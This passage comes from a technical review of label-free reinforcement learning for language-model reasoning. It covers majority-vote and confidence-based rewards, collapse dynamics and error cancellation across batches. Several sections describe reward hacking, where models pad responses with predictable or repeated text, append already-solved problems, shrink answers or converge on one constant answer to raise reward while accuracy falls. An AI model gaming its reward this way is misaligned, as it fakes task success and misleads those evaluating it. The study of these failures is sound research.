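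Among the three exceptions, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct during training where the greedy answer went from wrong to right, but alternated between correct and incorrect where the greedy answer went from right to wrong. The model's initial preference thus depended on how it was measured, and training followed the preference that the reward measured.

This supports the view that training on one problem mostly amplifies the model's existing tendencies, but it doesn't test voting directly, because the reward in these runs was the average log-probability of the tokens in a rollout, a measure of confidence, and the greedy answer need not be the majority answer. The sample is also small. With three changes in 25 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

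A run on 32 DAPO questions comes closer, since it used the majority-vote reward. He and colleagues had sampled 64 responses per question in advance and picked questions whose most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the responses. During training, each majority was taken over only eight rollouts, and at a few early steps it was correct on one or two of the 32 questions. This happened too rarely for the correct answers to take over. After 100 steps, every majority was wrong and agreement was nearly complete.

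Those early wins show that votes are noisy. He and colleagues found that the majority answer never changed on the four problems in the first table, but they counted 1,024 rollouts at each step. The majority answer to problem B started with only 6.6% of the rollouts. An answer that rare is missing from more than half of all groups of eight, so some other answer would usually win the vote. They argue that eight rollouts give reasonable stability in practice, which may be true for questions with a clear favourite but can't be true for problem B.

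### Close races between two answers

*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the stable-majority assumption with the probability that each answer wins when two answers start out nearly level.

Suppose B is slightly more probable than D on a multiple-choice question. D may still get more votes in a group of eight rollouts, and the update then makes D more probable and so more likely to win the next vote. Chance affects every vote, but the reward also widens any existing gap, so the first few votes matter most. After that, the leader is too far ahead for an ordinary run of bad luck to reverse the order. In simulations with eight rollouts per vote, the leader last changed in nine out of ten runs long before the typical run locked in, which Hwang and colleagues define as one answer reaching 95%.

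In the simplest case, with an independent score for each answer and small steps, they prove that

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > gap / (σ·√η))

Here Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the log-probabilities of the two leading answers, η is the effective step size, and σ is a constant calculated from the randomness of the votes. If the two answers start exactly tied, the runner-up wins half the time. If the gap equals σ·√η, the runner-up wins about 16% of the time, and if the gap is twice as large, about 2%. Dividing the step size by four halves the noise, which reduces a 16% chance to about 2%. Answers further behind never win in the limit of small steps. The theorem of He and colleagues therefore describes questions with a clear leader well, but fails on a predictable proportion of close ones.

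In a real network, the same parameters produce the scores of all the answers, so an update aimed at one score also moves the others. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training in a matrix called the kernel. Voting pushes down the scores of the trailing answers, and if B's score is more strongly connected to theirs than D's is, this pulls B down more than D. D may then be the most likely to win even though it starts slightly behind B. The simple formula leaves out this effect, and it matched the outcomes only with a step size 12 to 40 times larger than the real one.

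They tested the full account on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 500 questions per model from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of ten-option questions across many subjects. They used only questions where no option already had a probability of 95%. For each run, they simulated the race 2,000 times with the kernel measured at the start, and they fixed the predictions before training. Then they trained on one question at a time until one option's letter reached 95%.

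The Brier score measures the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The comparison was a logistic regression that used the initial gap, the largest probability and the entropy, and was fitted to the outcomes of the training runs. The simulations used no such outcomes, yet their Brier scores were lower by 0.057 to 0.084 in new training settings, in the second model family and in the larger model. Their scores were between about 0.12 and 0.16, and covered only runs whose outcome was uncertain according to the simulation. This is strong evidence that the state of the model before training largely determines the winner, or at least the odds. Such forecasts might also serve as a warning about doubtful questions.

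The exact percentages are less reliable. The simulations were overconfident for the two small models and underconfident for the 7-billion-parameter one, and Hwang and colleagues don't claim that the probabilities are calibrated. The two-leader formula also fails when a third answer is close behind. A check before training flagged 0.5% to 14% of runs for this reason, and in flagged runs with three or more close answers, a third answer won 31% to 61% of the time.

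The largest limitation is that every answer was a single letter. The model wrote no reasoning, so one next-token distribution gave its probability for each of the ten options. In the mathematics runs of Shafayat and colleagues, an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the solutions that lead to it, the possible answers aren't limited to a fixed list, and an update to one solution can affect many others. The single-letter training also left out KL penalties and the usual limits on the size of an update. The idea of an early race may well apply to long solutions, but nobody has shown that the formula does.

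Even where the law applies, luck in the early votes doesn't favour wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, so an upset on any of those would have improved accuracy. Upsets also happen early. When Hwang and colleagues continued training on questions that had locked in, none of the 1,792 winners was overtaken. Chance on separate questions is therefore a poor explanation for accuracy that starts to fall after hundreds of steps and keeps falling. Training questions together made upsets more common. In sets of 64 questions that shared parameters, the initial leader won on 68% of questions, compared with 83% without sharing.

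## How training on one question changes the answers to others

The model uses the same parameters to answer every question, which is why training on the questions together changed some of the winning answers in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. An update that makes 18 a more likely answer to the divisor question also slightly changes what the model writes about perfect squares and sums of cubes.

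Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the size of this effect. A question's gradient, computed from the rewards for its rollouts, is the direction in which an update on that question alone would move the parameters. In tests of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on eight questions, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 to 128 questions, each question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If every question had its own adjustable scores, as in the single-question theory, that share would be 100%.

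In any one step, a wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on the model's answer to its own question. The combined gradient from the whole batch has a far larger effect, and it can either improve the model's mathematics or push the model towards giving the same answer to every question.

### Errors that cancel within a batch

The error for each question is the gradient that the majority vote produces minus the gradient that a checker would produce. It is zero when the majority is correct. The error in the whole update is the sum of these errors, so it is larger when they point in the same direction.

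If B vectors of equal length point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about √B times as long as one of them. If they share a direction, even weakly, the length of the sum eventually grows in proportion to B. With ρ for the average cosine between pairs of vectors (1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are perpendicular), the formula is

length of the sum = length of one vector · √(B · (1 + (B − 1) · ρ))

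The table gives the length of the total error divided by the length of the correct update, assuming that a quarter of the majorities are wrong, every vector has length 1, ρ is 0.02 for the correct gradients, and the errors are perpendicular to the correct update.

| Questions in the batch | Errors in unrelated directions | Errors that share a direction (ρ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
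| 256 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A larger batch reduces the combined effect of unrelated errors, however many there are, but it can't fully remove the effect of errors that share a direction. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per step. At that size, the two kinds of error hardly differ in their effect, although unrelated errors can also cancel from one step to the next.

Wilson and colleagues tested which column describes real training by storing a compressed gradient for every rollout, which let them compute the update under any reward from the same responses. They used Qwen3-4B-Base with 256 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Before training, the average cosine between gradients for correct answers was 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on questions where it was wrong. For wrong answers, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about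 what a random reward produced, so the errors had almost no common direction at this stage.

On average, rewards from the majority vote and from the checker produced updates in nearly the same direction. Two updates computed from correct answers on separate halves of the questions had a cosine of only 0.606, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. When the majority vote supplied the rewards for one half and the checker for the other, the cosine was 0.600. After correcting for the noise from sampling questions, Wilson and colleagues estimate the cosine between the expected majority-vote and checker updates at 0.999. Their estimates for the five Qwen and Llama models they tested lie between 0.997 and 1.013 (sampling error can take them above 1).

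They also deliberately corrupted the checker's rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped about 20% of the rewards at random, the corrected cosine stayed at 1.01. When they flipped the same share by marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine dropped to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from correctness. The majority vote got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on these responses, and its cosine was 0.997. The similarity of the errors therefore mattered much more than their number.

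These comparisons leave out questions where no rollout is correct. The checker gives every rollout on such a question a reward of 0, so there is no correct gradient to compare with, but the model still trains on the answer that wins the vote. When Wilson and colleagues put these questions back in, the part of the vote's update perpendicular to the correct one grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the length of the correct update. The corrected cosine hardly changed, at 0.985, so these extra errors also seem to lack a common direction. But they make the update noisier, and a hard training set contains more of them.

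### Gains on questions with wrong majorities

If errors cancel, training on votes should sometimes correct a wrong majority answer, which the single-question theory rules out. Wilson and colleagues estimated from the gradients that the first update in their label-free run would raise the probability of correct responses on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong. The estimated increase came almost entirely from the other questions in the batch.

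They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps on votes and, in a parallel run, on correct answers. They tested on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, with 64 responses to each. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majorities (20%) were correct. Some majorities change by chance, since two samples from the same model can disagree. Comparing two halves of the responses gave a rate of about 7% for such changes. Of the 68 majorities that were originally correct, 3 became wrong.

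Training on correct answers still raised accuracy more. On all 500 problems, single-response accuracy rose by 24 points with votes and 26 with correct answers, but majority accuracy rose by 3 points with votes and 10 with correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer more often. It also corrected some wrong majority answers, but far fewer than training on correct answers did. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap, so the gap probably wasn't caused by too little cancellation within each batch.

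He and colleagues looked for the same effect with much less data. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 100 steps. Training strengthened the wrong answers, but it also corrected the model's greedy answers to two problems that were not used in training.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the earlier experiment on 25 problems, when the model trained on each directly. The model was evidently close to the correct answer on both, so a small change in its general behaviour could have been enough to correct them. The reward was also based on confidence, not on a majority vote.

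The run on 32 questions with mostly wrong majorities did use votes, and its accuracy was measured on whole benchmarks. By step 100 the model had settled on wrong answers to all 32 training questions, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had risen. Errors canceling out in a large, varied batch can't fully explain this, because hardly any correct majorities were available to provide a shared signal and every step used the same 32 questions. The wrong solutions must have contained something useful for other problems.

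### Output format and existing habits

The training may have helped mainly by improving the form of the responses. A model can lose points because it runs out of space, forgets to box its answer or rambles after finding it. Responses that share the majority answer all have an answer the parser can read, so rewarding them also rewards good form, even if the answer is wrong.

Wilson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their run with correct answers. Over the first eight steps, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84%, while the share of training questions with a correct majority hardly changed (34.4% to 34.8%). But better formatting is unlikely to explain all the gains in their label-free run. On the 134 hard problems, single-response accuracy doubled from 18.5% to 37.4%, a much larger relative increase than that in readable answers. The majority vote also excludes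 unreadable responses, so better formatting does not directly explain why 13 wrong majorities became correct.

A related explanation is that reinforcement learning brings out good habits that some models learned in pre-training, with little help from the reward. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own runs, citing the finding in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) that Qwen models benefit even from rewards unrelated to correctness. If so, a rise in a Qwen model's score is poor evidence that its votes carried useful information. This matters because Shafayat and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Wilson and colleagues all mainly trained Qwen models.

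Results from other model families suggest smaller gains. In scores that Wilson and colleagues collected from earlier work, training on votes raised the average of Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics benchmarks from 60.9% to 72.8%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 56.2% to 59.1%. Training on correct answers raised them to 73.1% and 60.4%, so the Llama model gained little even from correct answers. Unlike the Qwen model, it had also already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model family from that of format.

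The error-cancellation and format explanations are compatible. Wilson and colleagues show that correct gradients share a direction, but they don't show what the model learns from updates in that direction, which could partly be to write tidier responses. Their result suggests that random rewards help in a different way, because the update from a random reward had a cosine similarity near zero with the correct update at every batch size.

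### Why a constant answer may be easy to learn

As Shafayat and colleagues pointed out, a model that answers 1 to every question earns the full reward. A model with a separate, stable answer to each question does too, but it has to learn thousands of answers one by one. A single change could make the model answer 1 to every question, such as a higher probability for the token 1 at the start of a boxed answer. Updates from every question where the model's answers lean towards 1 would strengthen that change, while updates specific to one question mostly help only that question. This is a plausible explanation for the `\boxed{1}` outputs, but no one has traced them to a particular change in the parameters.

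### Thirty-two questions or sixteen thousand

If accuracy falls because of changes that questions share, the fall should depend on the number of training questions. He and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on random subsets of DAPO of different sizes. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 questions per step, so questions in smaller subsets repeated more often.

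| Questions in the training set | Average visits per question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | 38 | reward rises, correctness falls |
| 2,048 | 9 | reward rises, correctness falls |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | reward rises, correctness falls |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | reward rises, correctness falls |

The three smallest settings were repeated with three random seeds. Every run on 512 questions collapsed. None of the runs on 32 questions did, and their true reward stayed high while the agreement rate approached 1. For this model and these settings, the threshold for collapse lies between 128 and 512 questions, at least within 600 steps.

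Training on a small test set gives similar results to training on a small training set. He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, using all of them at every step. The agreement rate and the true reward rose and then levelled off, and accuracy improved on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. A run on all of DAPO with the same batch size showed the usual rise and fall. The small number of problems probably explains why Zuo and colleagues could make 80 passes over 30 AIME problems without a collapse. However, training can be stable even when the majority answers are wrong, as the run on 32 questions with wrong majority answers showed.

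He and colleagues suggest that a small training set causes "localized overfitting", in which the model memorises answers to a few questions without changing its general behaviour. They report a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 questions, and about twice that on 512. Their equation defines the divergence per response, but these figures are probably averages per token, because raising agreement on a question from 50% to nearly 100% requires a divergence of at least log 2, or about 0.69, per response. The twofold difference is also not large, and it could be a result of the collapse on 512 questions rather than an explanation for it. Training on 32 questions also improved scores on other problems, so the changes cannot have been purely local.

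A simpler explanation is that, under the update rule, a question contributes nothing to a step in which all eight of its rollouts agree. If each rollout gives the majority answer with probability 0.9, all eight agree 43% of the time. At 0.998, they agree 98% of the time. With 32 questions in the set and 32 in each batch, the model sees every question at every step. Once its rollouts nearly always agree on every question, the updates almost stop. In the run on 16,384 questions, most questions in a batch are new to the model, so the updates continue.

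The arithmetic is certain, but it is still a conjecture that this is why small runs stay stable. The experiment changed both the number of different questions and the number of times the model saw each one, so we can't tell which mattered. Training on 512 questions collapsed even though the model saw each one about 38 times, so collapse doesn't require a constant supply of new questions. Having many questions still undecided may be enough to cause it.

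Vanishing updates also explain only why a small run stops, not why updates from new questions would do harm. Wilson and colleagues found that such updates point in the right direction early in training.

### Questions that collapse together

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the harm. In Ding's simplest model there are N questions, each with two possible answers. The log-odds of the first answer to question i are

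zᵢ = uᵢ + λ · v

Here uᵢ is a parameter that affects only this question, v is a parameter that affects all of them in the same direction, and λ is the strength of that shared effect. On average, one training step changes the log-odds by

change in zᵢ = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (average of F over all questions)

where η is the step size and F is the average push that a vote gives a question. For groups of three rollouts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer. The first term is the sharpening of a single question. It gets weaker as N grows because each question is in the batch less often. The second term does not shrink with N, because every question in every batch trains v.

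If half the questions lean towards the first answer and half towards the second, the pushes cancel and v doesn't change. What happens after a small accidental shift depends on how confident the model is. The table shows F before and after a shift of 0.2 in the log-odds of every question.

| Initial probability of the first answer | Push before the shift | Push after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.048 | +0.067 |
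| 0.40 | −0.048 | −0.025 |
| 0.95 | +0.043 | +0.036 |
| 0.05 | −0.043 | −0.050 |

Training enlarges the shift for the undecided pair in the first two rows, because the positive push is now stronger than the negative one. It reverses the shift for the confident pair in the last two rows, where the negative push is stronger. The switch happens at probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.79.

The outcome is a race. Each question becomes more confident with training and eventually starts to resist the shared shift. With more questions this takes longer, while the shift grows at the same rate as before. Above a critical number of questions, the shift becomes large enough to turn the minority, and every question ends with the same answer. Ding's estimate of that number is

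critical N ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ² · log(F\*/F(a)))

where δ is the size of the accidental shift at the start, a is the initial log-odds of each question's preferred answer, and F\* is the largest value that F can take.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for the preferred answer, the critical number was 536. This is close to the sizes at which He and colleagues saw the change, but the match depends on the choice of λ, since other values gave critical numbers from 60 to 5,750. In runs above the critical number, agreement rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers. Runs below it stayed stable even with ten times as much training. If language models behaved this way, a small training set would prevent collapse permanently, not just delay it.

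Ding also trained a small neural network to decide whether the sum of three digits was greater than the sum of three others. The network learned briefly from correct answers and then from majority votes. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, and all six did with 512 or more. Ding then built a version whose preference always reverses when the two groups of digits swap places, so a change that favours the same answer for every input cancels out. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did after Ding added a strong shared bias. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network.

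Ding added a bonus for giving both answers equally often, which prevented a constant answer, but the ordinary network's accuracy still dropped to chance. The network gave a balanced mixture of answers by a rule unrelated to the sums. A shared error can therefore take forms other than a constant answer.

The theory was much worse at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding measured the coupling between questions before training and used it to simulate each setting. Counting a simulated chance of collapse above 50% as a prediction of collapse, the simulation was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often they collapsed, partly because the coupling changed during training in some networks. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the size of λ and the critical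 number are unknown for them.

The harmful shift in Ding's model starts as sampling noise, so it could be hard to see while accuracy is still rising. Wilson and colleagues found a possible early sign of a similar shift. Between steps 3 and 11 of their label-free run, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. The gap between the agreement rate and accuracy on the training questions also grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during the label-free run, but stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 in the run with correct answers.

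Those errors alone would not produce a collapse. The correct updates had a cosine of 0.400 from one step to the next, so if both figures stayed the same, the useful changes would build up faster than the harmful ones. For accuracy to fall, the errors must become more alike or the correct signal must weaken as training continues. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, far fewer than Shafayat and colleagues ran before accuracy fell, and did not analyse the sharp rise in entropy that began after step 15. Continuing the same measurements until accuracy collapses would show which change occurs.

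## Rewards based on the model's own confidence

A majority-vote reward depends only on the model's final answer. Confidence rewards score every token of a rollout, so stray text lowers the reward if it is hard to predict. A model also does not raise its confidence reward by giving the same answer to every question. But some text is easy to predict whatever the question, and a model can learn to raise its reward by writing more of it.

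### What raises each score

Three scores compete with self-certainty, the distance of the next-token distributions from the uniform distribution. Let pₜ be the distribution from which the model draws token t of a rollout, yₜ the token it draws, and T the number of tokens. He and colleagues write the three rewards as

- token-level entropy reward = −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(pₜ) = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v)
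- trajectory-level entropy reward = (1/T) · Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ)
- sequence probability = p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T)

The token-level reward depends on the whole distribution at each position, while the other two depend only on the probability of the token that the model drew. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token the model draws. The log-probability is −0.11 for the likely token and −2.30 for the unlikely one, and the average weighted by probability is −0.33. The two entropy rewards are therefore equal on average, but only the trajectory-level one is lower for a rollout because it contains an unlikely token.

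Sequence probability favours short responses, because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Averaging removes that preference but creates another.

| Response | Sequence probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at probability 0.9 | 0.35 | −0.105 |
| 50 tokens at probability 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.105 |
| The same 50 tokens, then 50 more at 0.99 | 0.003 | −0.058 |

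Leaving out 40 tokens makes the sequence probability almost 70 times higher, and on a mathematics problem those tokens may be most of the working. The average log-probability is the same for the first two responses, but it rises when the model adds 50 very predictable tokens. Repeating a phrase works well for this, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. The token-level entropy reward has the same weakness. Neither average favours length itself, though. Removing uncertain tokens also improves the score, so a short, formulaic response can do well too.

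As part of their theory, He and colleagues sketch a proof that a family of rewards, including both entropy rewards, always gives the more probable of two responses the higher score. The last row is also a counterexample to this claim, because the padded response is less probable but scores higher. Training on these rewards may still make the model more certain, but the sketch doesn't establish that for the averaged versions.

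Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, however improbable, so it mostly measures how close to zero the model puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In a four-token vocabulary like the one above, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 have a higher entropy, 0.71, but also a higher self-certainty, 2.42. A model can thus raise its self-certainty while still splitting its probability evenly between two good continuations. This may be why He and colleagues found the reward less aggressive than the others. But self-certainty is still an average over positions, so predictable padding can raise it too.

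Confidence rewards also keep training the model on questions where all rollouts give the same answer. Majority voting gives those rollouts equal rewards, so the question does not affect the update. Confidence scores, however, are almost never exactly equal, and the usual formula divides their differences by their spread. Two rollouts with scores of 12.000 and 12.001 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two with scores of 10 and 14. Training on a question that the model already answers correctly every time therefore keeps making its wording more predictable.

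### Five rewards on one model

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with majority vote, self-certainty, both entropy rewards and sequence probability as rewards. Each run made one pass through the data, about 270 steps. They tracked label accuracy, entropy, response length and accuracy on the same three held-out tests as before. They saw three kinds of failure.

- **Gradual decline:** with self-certainty and the majority vote, accuracy fell slowly and label accuracy held up better than with the other rewards. Neither run collapsed within the pass.
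- **Shrinking length:** with sequence probability, entropy fell and the responses became too brief.
- **Repetition:** with both entropy rewards, entropy fell because the model padded its responses with repeated text.

In the last two cases, the model grew more confident as its accuracy fell, in the way the formulas would suggest. He et al. propose average log-probability as a likely remedy for shrinking length. But that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which was already in the comparison and failed because the model repeated itself, so the change would probably replace shrinking length with repetition.

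The comparison used a separately tuned configuration for each reward. This is a fair way to compare how well each can do, but it makes differences in timing harder to attribute to the reward alone. For example, training on sequence probability or either entropy reward lasted longer before collapsing at a sampling temperature of 1.2 than at lower temperatures. Self-certainty did better at 1.0, because at 1.2 entropy stayed high and accuracy was lower.

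The results for self-certainty don't fit well with the paper's main claim. He and colleagues write that all label-free rewards produce a rise and then a fall, and differ only in when the collapse comes. In their sweeps, however, self-certainty was stable at every number of rollouts per question, "without collapse or significant improvement". Mini-batch size also hardly affected it, and they name it as the exception to their finding that a KL penalty doesn't prevent eventual collapse.

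We could reconcile these statements if the decline in the main comparison was small and would have grown in a longer run, but the sweeps don't show this. The run that collapsed after nearly four passes seems to belong to the majority-vote experiments, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their general argument for sharpening doesn't cover self-certainty. On their evidence alone, eventual collapse under this reward is still a prediction.

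### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward. Their main runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. Each step used 128 problems with seven rollouts per problem, and each run ended after 58 steps, or one pass through the problems. A control run used the same settings but based the reward on correct answers.

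For the 3-billion-parameter model, they report accuracy before training, after ten steps and at the end. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems.

| Test and reward | Before training | Step 10 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, self-certainty | 67.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 67.3% | 75.8% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500, self-certainty | 54.4% | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| MATH-500, correct answers | 54.4% | 59.6% | 63.6% |

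Training on self-certainty was ahead of the control run at step 10 but behind it at the end. Its whole gain came in the first ten steps, after which its scores dipped slightly while the control run's kept rising. The dip on MATH-500 was only three problems, with one response per problem, so it could easily be noise. Still, the scores did not improve further, and 48 more steps is a short period for detecting a slow decline. The smaller model produced repetitive nonsense at first but kept improving after step 10. Its MATH-500 score rose from 9.0% to 36.8% at step 10 and 53.0% at the end.

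The gains depended on what was rewarded, since the 3-billion-parameter model's performance deteriorated severely when Zhao and colleagues gave it random rewards. Training with self-certainty on mathematics alone also raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the control ended at 8.5%. The model trained on self-certainty had begun to write out its reasoning before the code.

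After training, self-certainty on MATH-500 was higher and still separated correct responses from incorrect ones. It did so better than in the control model, whose self-certainty had also risen. Confidence can therefore rise while a model improves, and Zhao and colleagues saw no reward hacking in this run.

### A fixed scorer and a current one

Standard Intuitor scores each response using probabilities from the model being trained, so the scorer changes with every update. Zhao and colleagues compared this with a version that used the original model to score every response. For this comparison, they used smaller training steps of 224 responses each.

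With the fixed scorer, the model learned at around step 100 to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. This extra text was easy for the original model to predict, so adding it raised the average confidence score. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed as the reward rose. This happened after about 22,400 responses, fewer than half as many as in the main run. Training stayed stable when the current model was the scorer, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer along with the model prevents this exploitation.

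Shafayat and colleagues had found the opposite for voting, where fixing the labels in advance made training more stable. The results probably differ because a fixed pseudo-label is a single answer, and the model can gain no more reward on a question once it gives that answer. A fixed scorer can reward any text, including kinds of text that the original model never wrote but would assign high probability. The fixed reward model of Gao and colleagues similarly became unreliable as responses moved away from its training data.

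Updating the scorer during training doesn't reliably prevent the trick, either. When Zhao and colleagues applied their original recipe to Qwen2.5-7B, the model solved the given problem and then moved on to an unrelated one. It did this even before training, and training on its own current self-certainty reinforced the behavior. They stopped it by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more rollouts. With these settings, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.0% on MATH-500 after 117 steps, again one pass, equal to the control. With a learning rate three times higher, accuracy rose briefly and then fell.

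How the score is used in the update also matters. Ordinary Intuitor uses self-certainty scores only to choose among rollouts the model has already written. Zhao and colleagues tried using self-certainty directly as a loss, which lets the update change the parameters in whatever direction makes the distributions more peaked. Accuracy also rose at first with this version, but then the model collapsed.

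### An earlier peak on the same problems

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind CoVo, trained several Qwen models on the same 7,500 MATH problems. They tested self-certainty and both entropy rewards, with 128 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and a KL penalty of 0.005. They followed the models up to step 80, about 1.4 passes through the problems.

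Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level. Some combinations of model and reward collapsed, with very large gradients and a sudden drop in response length. That drop shows that averaged rewards can favour short responses as well as padded ones. Only a Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving throughout, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its extensive training on mathematics.

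Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's responses on MATH-500 separates correct answers from correctly formatted ones:

| Step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its breakdown yields 261 correct answers and 235 wrong ones, so the two totals are probably swapped. Up to step 20, the score rose by 28 problems, but the number of correct answers did not increase. The model had only learned to format the answers it already found. Between steps 20 and 40, the number of correct answers fell by 28, which formatting can't explain, and the score returned almost exactly to its starting value.

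Zhang and colleagues argue that the model became overconfident. All three rewards lower entropy, which suppresses words such as "but", "wait" and "because" that tend to occur where entropy is high. At first, this shortens rambling responses, which can then reach a final answer before the length limit. Later, the model stops reconsidering its first idea. In the self-certainty runs, they found that the frequency of such words in Qwen2.5-3B's responses fell from 0.007 to 0.004 by step 20 and to 0.003 by step 40.

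The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Most of the fall in frequency came in the first 20 steps, when the number of correct answers hardly changed. In Qwen3-4B the frequency dropped from 0.053 to 0.044 by step 20 and then stayed almost constant, so a continuing loss of these words can't account for a later decline in that model. The counts also don't distinguish a "wait" that leads to a correction from one that doesn't.

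The claim that all three rewards lower entropy rests on a proof that doesn't cover self-certainty as Intuitor uses it. The proof follows the gradient of the self-certainty score itself, as in the direct version that collapsed for Zhao and colleagues, while Intuitor treats the score as a fixed number attached to each rollout.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards improved base models but did little for instruction-tuned ones, or made them worse. They attributed the difference to base models' higher initial entropy, which leaves more for the reward to reduce.

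In one experiment, researchers mixed the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward.

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Initial entropy | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear gain |
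| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | little or none |

The pattern agrees with their explanation, but mixing in the instruction-tuned model also improves the formatting of responses. If most of the early gain comes from repairing the format, mixtures that already format their answers well have less to gain, whatever their entropy. The experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of formatting. It's also uncertain whether some of the other runs started from base models. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, but in the paper by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B is an instruction-tuned model and its base version is called Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

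In other experiments, instruction-tuned models can gain. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH, compared with 49.4% for training on correct answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used only instruction-tuned models, and training on the token-level entropy reward improved them across several families and sizes on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and the science benchmark GPQA.

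Some of those gains again came from format. The Qwen2.5-Math models improved especially sharply because they had started at or near zero, often failing to follow the instructions. But models that already followed instructions well improved too. He and colleagues classify this work as test-time training, so it is a different test from one with thousands of new problems. The main results compare accuracy only before and after training, so they can't show whether it peaked in between.

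Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that confidence correlates most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response. This suggests one reason why average confidence over a whole response is easy to inflate. The final answer may take up only five tokens out of a thousand, so the reward can rise a good deal through higher confidence in the other 995.

### Longer runs

Agarwal and colleagues had proposed the two entropy rewards in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). Their trajectory-level reward was the logarithm of the sequence probability, without division by length, so it also tended to be higher for short responses. Zhang and colleagues added the division by length. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation in the post-training of large language models, but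 calls their analysis of why it works limited.

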